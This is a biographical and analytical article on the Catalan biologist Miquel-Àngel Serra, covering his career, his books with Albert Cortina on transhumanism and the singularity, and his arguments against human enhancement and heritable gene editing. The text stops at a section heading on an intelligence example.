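# Miquel-Àngel Serra: career, books and views on transhumanism and the singularity

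## Who is Miquel-Àngel Serra, and what did he do before writing about transhumanism?

Miquel-Àngel Serra Beltrán (Barcelona, 1961) is a Catalan biologist and research manager. Since 2013 he has written and spoken against transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to take people beyond their present physical and mental limits, mostly with Albert Cortina, a lawyer and urban planner. By 2013 Serra had spent about fourteen years at a European Commission research centre and three as a university dean, and had managed research in a neuropharmacology laboratory since 2005.

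The biologist Miquel-Àngel Serra is associated with a Spanish debate on the technological singularity largely because a newspaper ran his article on human enhancement alongside Cortina's on the singularity. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence changes society so much that nobody living before it could foresee the result. The two short opinion articles appeared on 29 September 2013 in the "Temas de debate" (topics for debate) section of the Barcelona daily *La Vanguardia*. Cortina's was the main analysis. Serra's companion piece discussed genes, implanted chips, perfectly doped athletes and the survival of the species, and did not use the word "singularity". The two men later reprinted both articles in the first of their three books, *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* (2015), whose subtitle joins the two subjects.

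### From biochemistry to research management

The fullest account of Serra's career is the profile printed beneath his article in that book. According to the profile, he has a doctorate in biology from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). The author's note to his later article *Human enhancement and functional diversity* (2022) gives the field more specifically as biochemistry and molecular biology, the study of the molecules in living cells and the reactions between them.

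In 1988 Serra joined the Joint Research Centre at its site in Ispra, in the Italian province of Varese. The centre is the European Commission's scientific service and provides research and technical advice for European policy. He worked there until 2002 on a series of European projects in human health and environmental toxicology, the study of how substances in air, water, soil and food harm living things, and at what dose.

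One paper from those years is probably his. In *Vanadate as an inhibitor of plant and mammalian peroxidases*, Serra, Sabbioni and colleagues (1989) studied how vanadate, a chemical form of the metal vanadium, affects peroxidases, which are enzymes that plants and animals use to oxidise molecules with hydrogen peroxide. They exposed several peroxidases to a wide range of vanadate concentrations and followed each reaction with a spectrophotometer, which measures how much light a sample absorbs. They then calculated the concentration that halved each enzyme's activity. It was 9.4 micromolar for the squash enzyme, 43 for horseradish and 535 for rat intestine, so the squash enzyme was more than fifty times as sensitive as the rat one. Vanadate did not inhibit a peroxidase from cow's milk, or catalase from beef liver, another enzyme that acts on hydrogen peroxide.

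The team also tested whether vanadium bound to the enzymes. They ran the mixtures through a gel that separates molecules by size, then traced the metal using radioactive vanadium in the horseradish samples and neutron activation analysis in the squash samples. Neutron activation analysis bombards a sample with neutrons and identifies its elements from the radiation they then give off. In both cases, vanadium was bound to the enzyme in a fixed proportion. The team offered only hypotheses about how the binding stopped the enzyme from working.

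The name, date and subject suggest that this paper is by Serra. His co-author, Enrico Sabbioni, specialized in trace metals at Ispra, and a metal's effect on plant and animal metabolism is a standard question in environmental toxicology. However, the abstract lists no affiliations, and "M. A. Serra" is a common enough signature in Spanish science that some doubt remains.

Serra returned to Spain in 2002 to become dean of the Faculty of Health Sciences at the Universitat Internacional de Catalunya, a private university in Barcelona. The post took him from research projects into academic administration. He also taught molecular and cell biology there as *profesor agregado*, a rank below full professor, and belonged to the university's Centre for Bioethics Studies. His membership of the centre is the first sign of an interest in ethics in his professional record. It came about a decade before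 he wrote on transhumanism in the press, so that interest predates his work with Cortina and on the singularity.

Since 2005 Serra has been research manager of the Laboratory of Neuropharmacology at Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF), a public university. The laboratory, which studies how drugs act on the nervous system, belongs to the Department of Experimental and Health Sciences and is in the Barcelona Biomedical Research Park. The pharmacologist Rafael Maldonado built up the group, which is known for work on addiction, pain and eating disorders, much of it in mice.

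A research manager in such a group keeps its experiments funded and lawful. The job usually involves finding grant calls, preparing applications, monitoring budgets, coordinating partners in international projects and reporting to funders. It requires understanding the science but does not normally include directing it. Serra has a relevant master's degree in science leadership and management, which UPF, the UAB and the Universitat de Barcelona offered jointly. He also teaches bioethics and research management.

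Serra's subjects broadened over the years. The 2015 profile lists specialist publications only in neuroscience and biochemistry. In 2024, the Universidad Militar Nueva Granada (UMNG) in Colombia published a profile of him for a bioethics congress that adds artificial intelligence, human enhancement, genome editing, transhumanism and the effect of all these on future generations. He writes about the ethics of these later topics, and his background in a related laboratory science gives him more authority on genes and brains than on computing.

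### Where the profiles disagree

Short biographies of Serra differ on two points, the first being where he took his doctorate. It was at the UAB according to the 2015 book, the 2024 congress profile and the author's note to his article *El repte de transformar l'ésser humà* ("The challenge of transforming the human being"), published in Quadern de les idees in 2019. It was at the Universitat de Barcelona according to two texts from 2017: the list of contributors in Temes d'Avui, a Catalan journal of theology and current affairs, and the sales page for *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* from Independent Publishers Group, a US book distributor.

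The UAB is much more likely to be correct. Serra himself coordinated the book that names it, and the later profiles repeat it. The two notes that differ are brief, and one is a bookseller's blurb. A simple mistake would explain them, since the Universitat de Barcelona shared in his master's degree and its name is easily confused with the UAB's.

His title at UPF also varies between sources. The usual one is "research manager", in Spanish, Catalan and English. The 2022 article uses "researcher", which is defensible because the 2015 profile describes him as a biomedical researcher by profession and a research manager by post. A book review by Xavier Vilella in Temes d'Avui uses "director of research", but this looks like a loose paraphrase, since no other profile supports it and the contributors' list in the same issue has "research manager". All the profiles place his career in universities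 and a public research centre, and none mentions a post in a biotechnology or genomics company.

### The terms of the debate

Serra's writings on transhumanism use a small set of terms, most of them borrowed from the movement he criticises. He takes many of his definitions from Humanity+, the international organisation formerly called the World Transhumanist Association.

In 2022 Serra quotes Humanity+'s definition, in which transhumanism is a movement that thinks people can and should use reason to make human life fundamentally better. The main means would be technologies, within reach of the general public, that put an end to ageing and make people's minds and bodies far more capable. A stronger definition also appears in his work with Cortina, and Cortina in 2013 and Serra in 2019 both attribute it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this definition, transhumanism is the belief in a "moral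 duty" (translated) to improve the species and to remove suffering, disease, ageing and even death. A person can want a technology to be widely available and still deny that anyone has a duty to use it, so an argument against the second definition does not automatically defeat the first.

Serra traces the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, who used it in 1957 to describe humanity's chance to improve itself through science and technology. Huxley's brother Aldous wrote *Brave New World* (1932), a novel about a society that breeds its members to specification. This history is correct, but Serra also writes in Quadern de les idees that the World Transhumanist Association continued a body Huxley had founded, which is wrong. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the association in 1998, more than twenty years after Huxley's death.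 Huxley gave the movement its name and an early statement of its hopes, but the organisations he helped set up, such as the World Wildlife Fund, had other purposes.

Humanity+ defines a *posthuman* as a possible future being whose basic capacities exceed ours so radically that it is "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". A *transhuman* is the stage between human and posthuman. Similarly, in Cortina's 2013 article, the transhuman is a human being undergoing change, with some powers above the normal, while the posthuman is part natural and part artificial and could not be mistaken for one of us. The definitions set no measurable threshold and depend on what people currently count as human, so people can dispute where the line falls.

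*Human enhancement* is the wider idea, and it does not require belief in posthumans. Serra defines it as any temporary or permanent improvement of a person's organic or functional traits by natural or, more particularly, artificial means. It differs from medicine because the person need not be ill and the intervention aims at a new ability. By this definition, an implant that gives a deaf person ordinary hearing is therapy, while one that lets someone with good hearing pick up ultrasound would be enhancement. Serra considers the distinction ethically important, and his objections to editing the genes of embryos draw on it.

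Serra places what he calls the *three pillars* of transhumanism under enhancement: superintelligence, superlongevity and superwellbeing. Superintelligence is the capacity to outdo the best human brains in practically every field, from scientific creativity to social skill. In discussions of AI the word nearly always refers to a machine, but the Humanity+ text that Serra cites also applies it to upgraded people, and lists drugs, brain implants, brain-computer links and mind "uploading" among the possible routes. Superlongevity means more years of healthy life and a right to choose when, or whether, to die. Some of its supporters, such as the researcher Aubrey de Grey, regard ageing as a disease that medicine could learn to control. Superwellbeing is freedom from illness and suffering. Serra illustrates it with a passage in which Humanity+ defends parents' right to use genetic medicine or embryo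 screening to raise the odds of a healthy, happy and talented child.

Cortina took his account of the *singularity* from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and Google engineer. In this account, technological progress accelerates as artificial intelligence grows, human and machine intelligence merge, and the non-biological intelligence of posthumans eventually spreads through the universe. Kurzweil dates the turning point to 2045. In a 2001 essay that Serra quotes, Kurzweil calls "the merger of biological and nonbiological intelligence" the most significant implication of the process. The merger links the singularity to human enhancement, since in Kurzweil's view people would go through the change by altering themselves. However, someone could expect machines to surpass humans without expecting the two to merge.

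Serra writes that Kurzweil introduced the concept of the singularity, but the idea is older. Kurzweil made it famous, above all with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about technical progress accelerating towards a "singularity" in human history, beyond which life as we know it could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term its current link to superhuman intelligence, most influentially in a 1993 essay. Serra's error makes the singularity look more like one man's prediction than it was, but it does little harm to his argument, which is about the forecast rather than who made it first.

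*NBIC* stands for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The term became common through a report on combining the four fields to improve human performance, which Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited in 2002 for the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. The fields are grouped together because each supplies tools to the others. For example, computing makes it possible to read a genome or interpret brain signals. Serra uses the term loosely, and his list of emerging technologies includes robotics, 3D printing, mobile phones and networks of connected sensors as well as genome editing and artificial intelligence.

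## How did the work with Albert Cortina begin, and what public roles followed?

Serra's collaboration with Cortina grew out of a workshop on human enhancement in June 2013 at Poblet, a Cistercian monastery in southern Catalonia. Gennaro Auletta, an Italian philosopher of science, taught the workshop, and the prior of Poblet, Lluc Torcal, who has degrees in physics and philosophy, gave theological guidance. In La Vanguardia's interview *Albert Cortina* (2015), Cortina said that he and Serra both took part, and that in September they thought of opening the subject to general readers. In 2020, recalling how his book with Serra was made, he dated the workshop to July. June is more likely, since both the book and the 2015 interview give it, and the book's acknowledgements place a different seminar, on environmental ethics in Cáceres, in July.

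Cortina already wrote for *La Vanguardia*. Its "Temas de debate" section suited the plan because in each instalment two experts addressed one topic. The articles of 29 September 2013 filled a double page in print and went online, where comments stayed open for twelve months. By the end, 213 people had sent in 223 texts. Cortina remembered that the first were brief, like most web comments, and the later ones longer. He and Serra coordinated the exercise, which they called "Debate 3.0", and helped contributors submit their texts in an orderly way.

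Cortina and Serra reprint the comments in order, and the first nine date from 1 to 4 October 2013. Salvador Simó, an occupational therapist, wrote that before hoping to live for ever we should prevent the deaths of other people, fifty thousand a day by his count. Francisco Martín, a doctoral student, imagined scarcity creating a gap between supermen and ordinary people if microchips needed a material that had almost run out. The geographer Jaume Busquets pointed out that people have always extended their bodies with tools, and that extending them inwards, as far as the brain, is new. He also questioned Cortina's claim that love and altruism drive human evolution, arguing that hatred and selfishness are part of our natural design too.

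Six of the nine refer to Cortina's article and only two to Serra's. Three of the writers were architects or geographers, professions close to Cortina's field of town planning and landscape. Martín also mentioned an earlier conversation about Hollywood. So the debate probably started among people Cortina knew.

Better-known people also took part. The philosopher Victoria Camps argued that knowing we must die shapes how we live, and doubted that longer lives would be happier. The physicist David Jou recalled the charge that religion was the opium of the people, and thought the promises of technology might now dull our sense of responsibility in the same way. Ricard Solé, a physicist and biologist, thought a world that gave education the importance it deserves would probably be posthuman already, whereas ours, with its wars and unschooled children, is "sadly prehuman" (translated). Cardinal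 Gianfranco Ravasi and the Tibetan Buddhist monk Thubten Wangchen also contributed.

### The first book

Fragmenta, a Barcelona publisher, brought out *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* in March 2015. The book has more than 500 pages. The two newspaper articles, with their author profiles, take up six of them, and the comments fill about 450. In a final chapter of some 35 pages, "¿Presente o futuro?" (present or future?), the two coordinators list 51 keywords alphabetically and attach 250 questions to them. The book also has a bibliography, an index of contributors and 24 photographs by David Molina. Serra wrote only the two-page article alone, and he wrote the introduction and the last chapter with Cortina.

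The coordinators also drew ten general questions from the debate. Some are close to Serra's subjects, such as whether humans, transhumans and posthumans could live together. Others are recognisably Cortina's, such as what caring for Creation means to believers, or how smart cities might strengthen citizenship and good government.

The book gives its number of participants as 213, but its publicity often mentions 215 voices, probably because that figure includes the two coordinators. A notice of the third edition, *La editorial Fragmenta reedita "¿Humanos o posthumanos?" y "El cerebro espiritual"* (Salmerón, 2021), gives 215 people for the book and 213 for the newspaper debate.

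The authors gave their royalties to SOM Fundació Catalana Tutelar Aspanias, a foundation that supports people with intellectual disabilities. According to SOM, more than 200 people attended the book's launch on 23 March 2015 at La Pedrera, the Gaudí building in Barcelona. The journalist Ariadna Oltra chaired a discussion between Camps, the philosopher and theologian Francesc Torralba, the physicist Jorge Wagensberg and Joan Majó, an engineer and former industry minister. Serra and Cortina spoke, as did the editor of *La Vanguardia*, Màrius Carol, the publisher Ignasi Moreta and the Catalan minister for territory and sustainability, Santi Vila. Josep M. Mallarach, an environmental scientist, represented the other authors. SOM's president, Jordi Costa, saw the gift as a sign that people with intellectual disabilities should belong to any society that called itself posthuman.

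The third edition reached bookshops in March 2021. Moreta called it a reprint and said that other publishers would have let the book go out of print by then. Salmerón reports more than 150 press items, about thirty videos, and over a hundred related activities, some in Latin America. These figures probably come from the publisher, and they measure publicity rather than readership.

### Who was missing from the debate

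In the preface, Carol describes most of the participants as recognised experts in their fields. They came from many professions and several religions, but their opinions of transhumanism varied less. José Ángel García Cuadrado, who reviewed Cortina and Serra in 2016 for the theology journal *Scripta Theologica*, found positions ranging from nihilism to evolutionary fatalism, but judged that the most common arguments opposed posthumanism. Contributors generally welcomed technology that cures disease. Their most frequent criticism was that enhancement without personal choice or equal distribution would create a ruling elite and leave everyone else at its mercy. Many also wanted society to deal with hunger and poverty first. García Cuadrado noted that the participants were educated people, largely from Barcelona, and that the debate was not a referendum.

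He names no declared transhumanist among them. The philosopher Sandra Ruiz, who reviewed the book for the Universidad Católica de Valencia in October 2015, doesn't name one either. She lists Buddhists, Catholics, Jews, Muslims, Sufis, Bahá'ís and non-believers. Carol even credits the participants with "a common vision" (translated). Much of the discussion drew on Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, but only as authors whom other people quoted. Debate 3.0 is therefore a good record of how educated Catalans reacted to transhumanist ideas, but it gives little sense of how transhumanists would have replied.

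Both reviewers liked the project more than they admired the book as scholarship. García Cuadrado called the book experimental, halfway between popularisation and open debate, and more useful for gauging public opinion than for academic study. He found the concept of nature that many contributors appealed to rather vague. He criticised the posthumanists more strongly, finding their proposals philosophically shallow because they had not first defined the human. Ruiz, in *Nuevos delirios a la sombra de la tecnología*, praised the range of perspectives and the keywords but found the book repetitive because so many contributors made the same points. She identified nine recurring concerns, including who would decide how far intervention may go and by what standard. According to her, none of the contributors used catastrophist language, and all accepted that new technology does good.

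Xavier Vilella's review in Temes d'Avui was warmer. He approved of the broad, critical debate and of the attempt to ground it in humanism, democracy and the common good. However, Serra and Cortina both had articles in the same issue, so his review carries less weight as an outside judgement.

### The summer course and the books of 2016

From 2 to 4 September 2015, the two men directed a course at the Universidad Internacional Menéndez Pelayo (UIMP), a Spanish public university known for its summer programme in Santander. The course, "Technological singularity, human enhancement and neuroeducation" (translated), covered one subject a day, and each day ended with a discussion between speakers and students. Neuroeducation applies findings about the brain to teaching. The Fundación Tatiana Pérez de Guzmán el Bueno, which funds neuroscience research, sponsored the course.

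Cortina and Serra (2016) turned most of the talks into a book, *Humanidad Infinita*, spelled *Humanidad∞* on the cover. They divided the work much as they had in the newspaper. Cortina opens the part on the singularity with a chapter on the three pillars, and Serra opens the part on enhancement with a survey of existing, emerging and hypothetical techniques. Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of artificial intelligence research in Spain, and Torralba also wrote for the singularity part. The geneticist Nicolás Jouve and the philosopher Elena Postigo joined Serra in the part on enhancement. José Ignacio Murillo, Francisco Mora, Jon Andoni Duñabeitia, Yuriem Fernández and Fabricio Ballarini covered neuroeducation. Ballarini had been unable to travel to Santander. Solé gave a talk on synthetic life, but the book does not include it.

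This volume contains more disagreement about the singularity than the reviewers found about posthumanism in the first volume. López de Mántaras doubted it would ever arrive, while Eduardo Fernández, a telecommunications engineer and entrepreneur in Silicon Valley, was convinced it would. The coordinators call Fernández a techno-optimist and acknowledge the differences of opinion in their epilogue.

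The prologue, by the microbiologist César Nombela, then rector of UIMP, is less even-handed. He rejects neutral positions and takes human dignity as his reference point. He doubts that much of the transhumanist programme is feasible, because altering an embryo's development is very different from directing a whole life and reshaping a person's spiritual faculties. He also draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's argument that people whose genes others have chosen can change their opinions but not their genes, and may come to see much of their life as the result of someone else's decision.

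The third book, *Singulares* (Cortina Ramos and Serra, 2016), deals with the ethics of emerging technologies for people with "functional diversity", a term that activists in Spain proposed in 2005 to replace "disability". The term presents differences in ability as part of human variety. Ediciones Internacionales Universitarias in Madrid published both this book and *Humanidad∞*, and the name of the Fundación Tatiana is on the cover of *Singulares*. Herranz González describes the book's four parts in *Publicaciones destacadas*, a round-up of new titles for Imserso, the Spanish agency for older people and social services. The first part covers functional diversity, augmented capacities and enhancement, the second covers technology for physical and sensory disabilities, and the third covers intellectual or cognitive disability. The last presents projects that have used new technology to improve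 people's abilities and inclusion. The subject follows naturally from the gift to SOM, and the coordinators had to consider people who need an implant or a prosthesis every day.

### What the two men share, and where they differ

On 3 January 2016 Serra and Cortina published a joint article in the Madrid daily *El País*. It is the clearest statement of their common position, and parts of it match the introduction and epilogue of *Humanidad∞* almost word for word. They concede that the wish to improve ourselves belongs to human nature, and that people have pursued it through fire, the wheel, the computer, language, art and religion. They worry about enhancing healthy people so much that a gulf opens between them and everyone else. They also stress that many technologies have two uses. A chip under the skin that opens a door without a key can also reveal where its wearer is, and the gene-editing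 technique CRISPR, which can help to wipe out dangerous parasites, can also change human DNA permanently.

Part of their objection is political. Enhancement might reach only the rich, or serve an elite in an undemocratic "noocracy" (rule by superior minds). Markets or armies might reduce people to sensors or products. The authors regard transhumanism as philosophical cover for the technological side of neoliberalism. They also fear for the species, because people now propose to intervene directly in their own evolution, which could lead to humanity's disappearance. Fair access would answer much of the political objection, but not the fear for the species.

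In the article, Serra and Cortina want a broad debate across disciplines, democratic control, and a global ethics based on human dignity and the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They do not call for a general ban. They argue that society needs this debate whether or not the transhumanists' hopes are illusory, so their case does not depend on predicting that posthumans or the singularity will arrive. It also makes no appeal to religious belief.

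Cortina's own texts are more openly spiritual. In 2013 he wrote that "evolution goes towards the Spirit" (translated) and that natural law, a moral order that people can discover in nature through reason, underlies legislation and a universal ethics. He later called his alternative to transhumanism "advanced humanism", in which technology serves people and the biosphere, the humanities guide scientific progress, and human beings remain open to the transcendent. His fullest short account is in Fundació Casa de Misericòrdia de Barcelona's *Intel·ligència artificial i transhumanisme* (2017), where he describes a human being as an embodied spirit and quotes Pope Francis on God's direct action in the emergence of persons. By 2020 his language was harsher, and he described transhumanism's "globalist agenda" (translated) as unstoppable.

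Cities are his other distinctive interest. In his 2013 article, he turns from altered bodies to "smart cities", which manage themselves through data networks, and asks whether these networks will spread power or lead to cybernetic totalitarianism. In September 2016 he reused Cortina and Serra's title for a talk at a UIMP meeting on ageing, which he began with the human habitat and smart cities.

Serra usually starts from particular techniques, their medical uses and their risks, and then asks what rules they need. The titles of their articles in the 2017 issue of Temes d'Avui show how he differs from Cortina: Cortina's is about "ecological conversion" and Serra's is about "scientific limits and bioethical perspective" (both translated). The difference is one of emphasis, since Serra also signed the introduction to the first book, which opens with life aspiring to unite with the transcendent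 and closes with hope in the Spirit.

### Serra's later appearances

The books led to interviews and talks. By October 2015 Serra and Cortina had given a joint interview to RNE 5, the news channel of Spanish public radio. On 16 March 2017 both spoke at a study day on artificial intelligence and transhumanism at the Palau Macaya in Barcelona. The Fundació Casa de Misericòrdia, a Catholic children's charity, hosted the event, and more than 170 people attended, many of them from education. Serra was on the artificial intelligence panel, although his paper was about emerging technologies and human enhancement, with a focus on the genome. He saw promise in changing genes to treat patients but had serious ethical doubts about doing so in healthy people.

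Later that year Serra wrote for the Temes d'Avui issue on artificial intelligence and transhumanism. Torcal, Torralba, Postigo and López de Mántaras also contributed, reuniting much of the circle from Poblet and Santander.

In June 2021 Serra spoke about the distinction between therapy and enhancement at the Razón Abierta ("open reason") congress on transhumanism, held at the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria, a Catholic university near Madrid. The programme doesn't give the year, but it lists 17 June as a Thursday, which fits 2021, and the Covid rules and a speaker's 2021 book also suggest that year. He shared a panel on experimental science and medicine with Jouve, who spoke on CRISPR, and the neurologist Juan Pablo Romero. Cortina spoke the next day on transhumanism and human rights. This time a prominent transhumanist, the University of Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, gave the opening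 lecture, in which he asked whether transhumanism and posthumanism were reality or fiction.

According to the congress programme, Serra later worked again for the European Commission at Ispra, where he led a project on technology for detecting nanoplastics, which are extremely small particles of plastic. By then he was a scientific collaborator of the neuropharmacology laboratory at Universitat Pompeu Fabra.

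Catholic institutions gave Serra many of his platforms after 2016, and all three reviewers of the first book wrote for theology journals or a Catholic university. This indicates where criticism of transhumanism found an audience, but it is weak evidence of Serra's own beliefs, because the same hosts also invited Sandberg and López de Mántaras. Other important venues, including UIMP and the two newspapers, were not religious.

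The most recent event connected with him is the eleventh International Congress of Bioethics, which the public Universidad Militar Nueva Granada held in Cartagena de Indias from 13 to 15 November 2024. Its theme was human fragility and peace. The university's profile of him on the congress website, *Miquel Ángel Serra Beltrán*, suggests that the organisers expected him as a guest, but it gives no title for a talk. The university's closing statement, *Declaración Bioética Cartagena de Indias, 2024* (2024), lists no speakers, so whether he spoke is unconfirmed. The profile also describes him as still managing research at Pompeu Fabra and omits the nanoplastics project, so the organisers may have reused an older biography.

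## What does Serra argue about enhancing human beings?

Serra has several objections to human enhancement and usually presents them together. Most appear in a 2013 newspaper article of about 400 words, and he developed some in his speech at the launch of *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* in March 2015. His 2022 article in the journal *Mètode* covers the biology and adds an argument from disability. Some of these objections are much stronger than others, and a reader could accept one and reject the rest.

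### The disappearance of the species

In the article that Cortina and Serra reprinted, Serra begins with Albert Camus's remark that man is the only creature who refuses to be what he is. Serra thinks this refusal explains our success as a species, since it took us from the African savannah to outer space. But transhumanists also want to alter the genome, and changes to embryos, eggs or sperm pass to descendants. He expects that enough of these changes would produce beings who are no longer human. Humans as we are now would then disappear, perhaps after a period of submission to the posthumans. In his 2017 talk for the Fundació Casa de Misericòrdia de Barcelona, he called this the greatest risk of the technologies that transhumanists favour.

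Serra uses "disappearance" mainly to mean that altered descendants would replace us, which need not involve anyone dying early. So he has to show that replacement would be bad in itself. He appeals to dignity, which he considers inalienable and common to everyone who shares human nature. In *Mètode*, he also quotes UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome, which calls it "the heritage of humanity". His quotation leaves out the words "in a symbolic sense", and without them the sentence sounds more like a reason to keep the genome as it is.

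Nick Bostrom answered objections of this kind in his essay *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He argued that cancer and dementia are natural too, so a trait is not worth keeping just because it is natural. He thought posthumans could have dignity without taking any from ordinary humans. He also doubted that enhancement would divide humanity into two species, and expected a continuum of people altered in different ways and to different degrees. Biology gives him some support, because populations normally become separate species when they stop interbreeding, and a few edited genes would not cause that. The geneticist Marfany (2025), in *¿Es posible la mejora genética humana?*, asks whether we will create a new species or an improved version of the present one, and warns that nobody can predict the distant future.

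At the launch, Serra quoted one of the book's 250 questions: can human beings, for the first time, "direct" their own genetic evolution instead of leaving it to chance or, for believers, to Providence? The legal philosopher Bellver Capella's critique of Bostrom in *El debate sobre el mejoramiento humano y la dignidad humana* contains almost the same sentence, without the mention of Providence. Bellver Capella then asks whether choosing other people's genes would be an insidious form of domination or would free the species from its biology. Serra fears domination, and gives both a social and a biological argument for that fear.

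### Cooperation, wealth and power

Serra argues that humans succeeded in evolution because they cooperate, and that selfishness would have held them back. He suspects that enhancement would serve a few people at the expense of the rest. His evolutionary argument is weak evidence against enhancement. Cooperation helped our ancestors, but that does not show that people with better memories or longer lives would cooperate less. Some defenders of enhancement even want to use it to make people more altruistic, as the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed in *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

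Serra's argument about access is better. He argues that the richest people would probably get the new techniques first, gain further advantages from them, and could end up ruling everyone else. In 2013 he illustrated this with the films *Gattaca*, *The Island* and *Elysium*. In his launch speech, *Presentació del llibre ¿Humanos o posthumanos?* (2015), he cited a forecast by the charity Oxfam Intermón that the richest 1% would own more than the other 99% by 2016. He wanted science to help reverse such inequalities before anyone pursued "unnecessary" enhancements (translated), and he feared economic oligarchies more than political ones.

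Bostrom replies that societies already contain people with very unequal powers and restrain the strong through law. That is true, though the law often fails to restrain them. Fair access to enhancement would weaken the argument but add to the fear for the species, because more people would change.

### Freedom and happiness

Serra makes his argument about freedom in one sentence of the 2013 article. After imagining people whose implanted chips let them communicate mentally with each other and with supercomputers, he writes that changes to neurons and behaviour could alter how we deliberate and so compromise our freedom. The premise is sound, since deliberation depends on the brain. But education, coffee and antidepressants also change the brain, and Serra gives no test for distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones. A sharper memory might even improve deliberation. The worry is strongest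 when someone else controls the device or the user cannot switch it off.

Serra's argument about happiness comes mainly from the launch speech. He quotes the philosopher Norbert Bilbeny, who wrote in *La Vanguardia* that the wish to be happy compensates us for being mortal. Serra asks what compensation posthumans would need if they were immortal, and suspects that their happiness would be a mirage, like Dorian Gray's. However, a person who doesn't need compensation for a loss can still enjoy life. Serra also quotes Bilbeny's view that happiness lies in desiring, and in knowing and enjoying that one desires. An immortal could presumably do this too.

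The philosopher Bernard Williams made a stronger case in his essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973), arguing that an endless life would eventually exhaust the desires that give a person reasons to go on living. But his argument applies only to endless life, and most research on ageing aims to add healthy years.

### Therapy and enhancement

Serra does not object to technology in the body as such. In 2013 he called the results of regenerative medicine and robotics desirable. In 2015 he said that the wish to improve is praiseworthy and legitimate when a person is in "a situation of weakness" (translated), for example through ill health, provided that people respect themselves, others and nature and, above all, are open to the Spirit. He left this last, religious condition out of his later articles.

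Serra's chapter in *Humanidad∞* (2016), subtitled "myths and realities" (translated), surveys genetic, organic, pharmacological, computational and cognitive techniques. In the epilogue, Cortina and Serra stress the chapter's point that these fields have "immense" power to cure (translated), along with the risks of misuse. His chapter in *Singulares* covers editing the human genome for clinical use and, in the words of its subtitle, the "impact on future generations" (translated). In Quadern de les idees in 2019, he wanted researchers to use the new editing techniques against diseases, as they were already doing with some cancers and rare disorders.

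Serra doesn't always distinguish consistently between treatment and enhancement. In their *El País* article, Cortina and Serra define enhancement as strengthening healthy people rather than curing the sick. Yet their list of interventions that would turn us into transhumans includes stem cells that regenerate "old or damaged" tissue (translated). Repairing damaged tissue is ordinary regenerative medicine, which Serra had praised in 2013.

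The philosopher John Harris, a leading defender of enhancement, thinks the line has no moral significance. In *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), he used vaccination as an example. A vaccine gives a healthy person a new resistance, which makes it an enhancement by Serra's definition, but hardly anyone objects to vaccines for that reason. Harris judges an intervention by how much good or harm it does.

Savulescu makes a related point in *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, which he wrote with Sarah Munday in 2021. The paper treats intelligence as continuous with intellectual disability. Any threshold on such a scale is partly a convention. The company Genomic Prediction offered to test embryos for a predicted IQ below 75, although the usual cut-off for intellectual disability is 70, so some of the embryos it flagged would have been in the low normal range.

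These replies show that the line between therapy and enhancement is blurred, but most cases are still clear. Treating leukaemia is therapy, and breeding for athletic records is not. Serra's distinction is useful as a rough guide to priorities, but less so as a reason to forbid something, because it wrongly classes prevention as enhancement.

### The case against germline editing

In *Mètode*, Serra concentrates on heritable gene editing. One danger is mosaicism, in which edited and unedited cells end up in the same body. This can happen when the editing tool keeps working after a fertilised egg has begun to divide. Doctors can test only a few cells of an embryo, so they can't be sure what the others contain. The tool may also cut DNA at places that resemble its target, and even a cut in the right place can have unintended effects. Serra also warns of changes in how genes are switched on and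 off, immune reactions and damage to the genome.

Serra notes that these risks also arise when doctors edit a patient's body cells. But a sick adult can consent to them and does not pass them on. A germline change passes to descendants, in whom it can interact with new mutations, other genetic variants and unknown environments. Serra doubts that anyone could guarantee to reverse it. Defenders of editing reply that ordinary reproduction is unpredictable too, since every child is born with dozens of new mutations. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands zero risk, but it does not justify adding a risk that could be avoided.

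Serra takes another objection from the bioethicist Ioana Petre, who warns that editing could reduce the variety of the human gene pool. Carrying two different versions of a gene is sometimes an advantage. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. If many parents chose the same "best" versions, such protection could disappear. But a few thousand edited children among more than 100 million births a year would make no measurable difference to the gene pool. Serra also takes up the philosopher Françoise Baylis's more immediate concern about the burden on women, who would face hormone treatment, egg retrieval, the risks of pregnancy and social pressure.

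Serra's main example of what can go wrong is He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had edited twin girls as embryos to protect them against HIV. According to Telos, the Fundación Telefónica's magazine, his team altered the *CCR5* gene in 31 embryos from seven couples in which the father had HIV. Serra stresses that the twins' embryos were healthy. Doctors could already prevent infection from the father by washing the sperm, so editing exposed the girls to risks for very little benefit. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019.

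Serra lists three initiatives as reactions to the case: a World Health Organization registry, a global observatory, and ARRIGE, an association for responsible genome editing. Only the registry could have been a reaction, because the observatory's proposers and ARRIGE's founders had both gone public in March 2018, eight months before He's announcement.

In January 2015, scientists and ethicists meeting in Napa, California, recommended strongly discouraging clinical germline editing, opening public discussion, supporting transparent research and convening an international group to advise on policy. David Baltimore and his co-authors published these recommendations in *Science* four days before the La Pedrera launch, where Serra praised the proposals in his speech. In 2022 he concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers have resolved the safety problems and society has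 reached a broad consensus.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, set different conditions in its 2018 report on genome editing and reproduction. It found heritable editing acceptable in principle if the intervention is consistent with the future person's welfare and does not increase disadvantage, discrimination or division in society. The Council rejected the line between therapy and enhancement by not limiting editing to disease, but its second condition addresses Serra's concern about inequality.

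In his only sentence on the Nuffield report, Serra says that it and a 2020 report from the US National Academies accept non-therapeutic uses if inequalities are reduced. This is roughly right for the Nuffield report but misleading for the National Academies report, which would have restricted any first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene.

### The intelligence example

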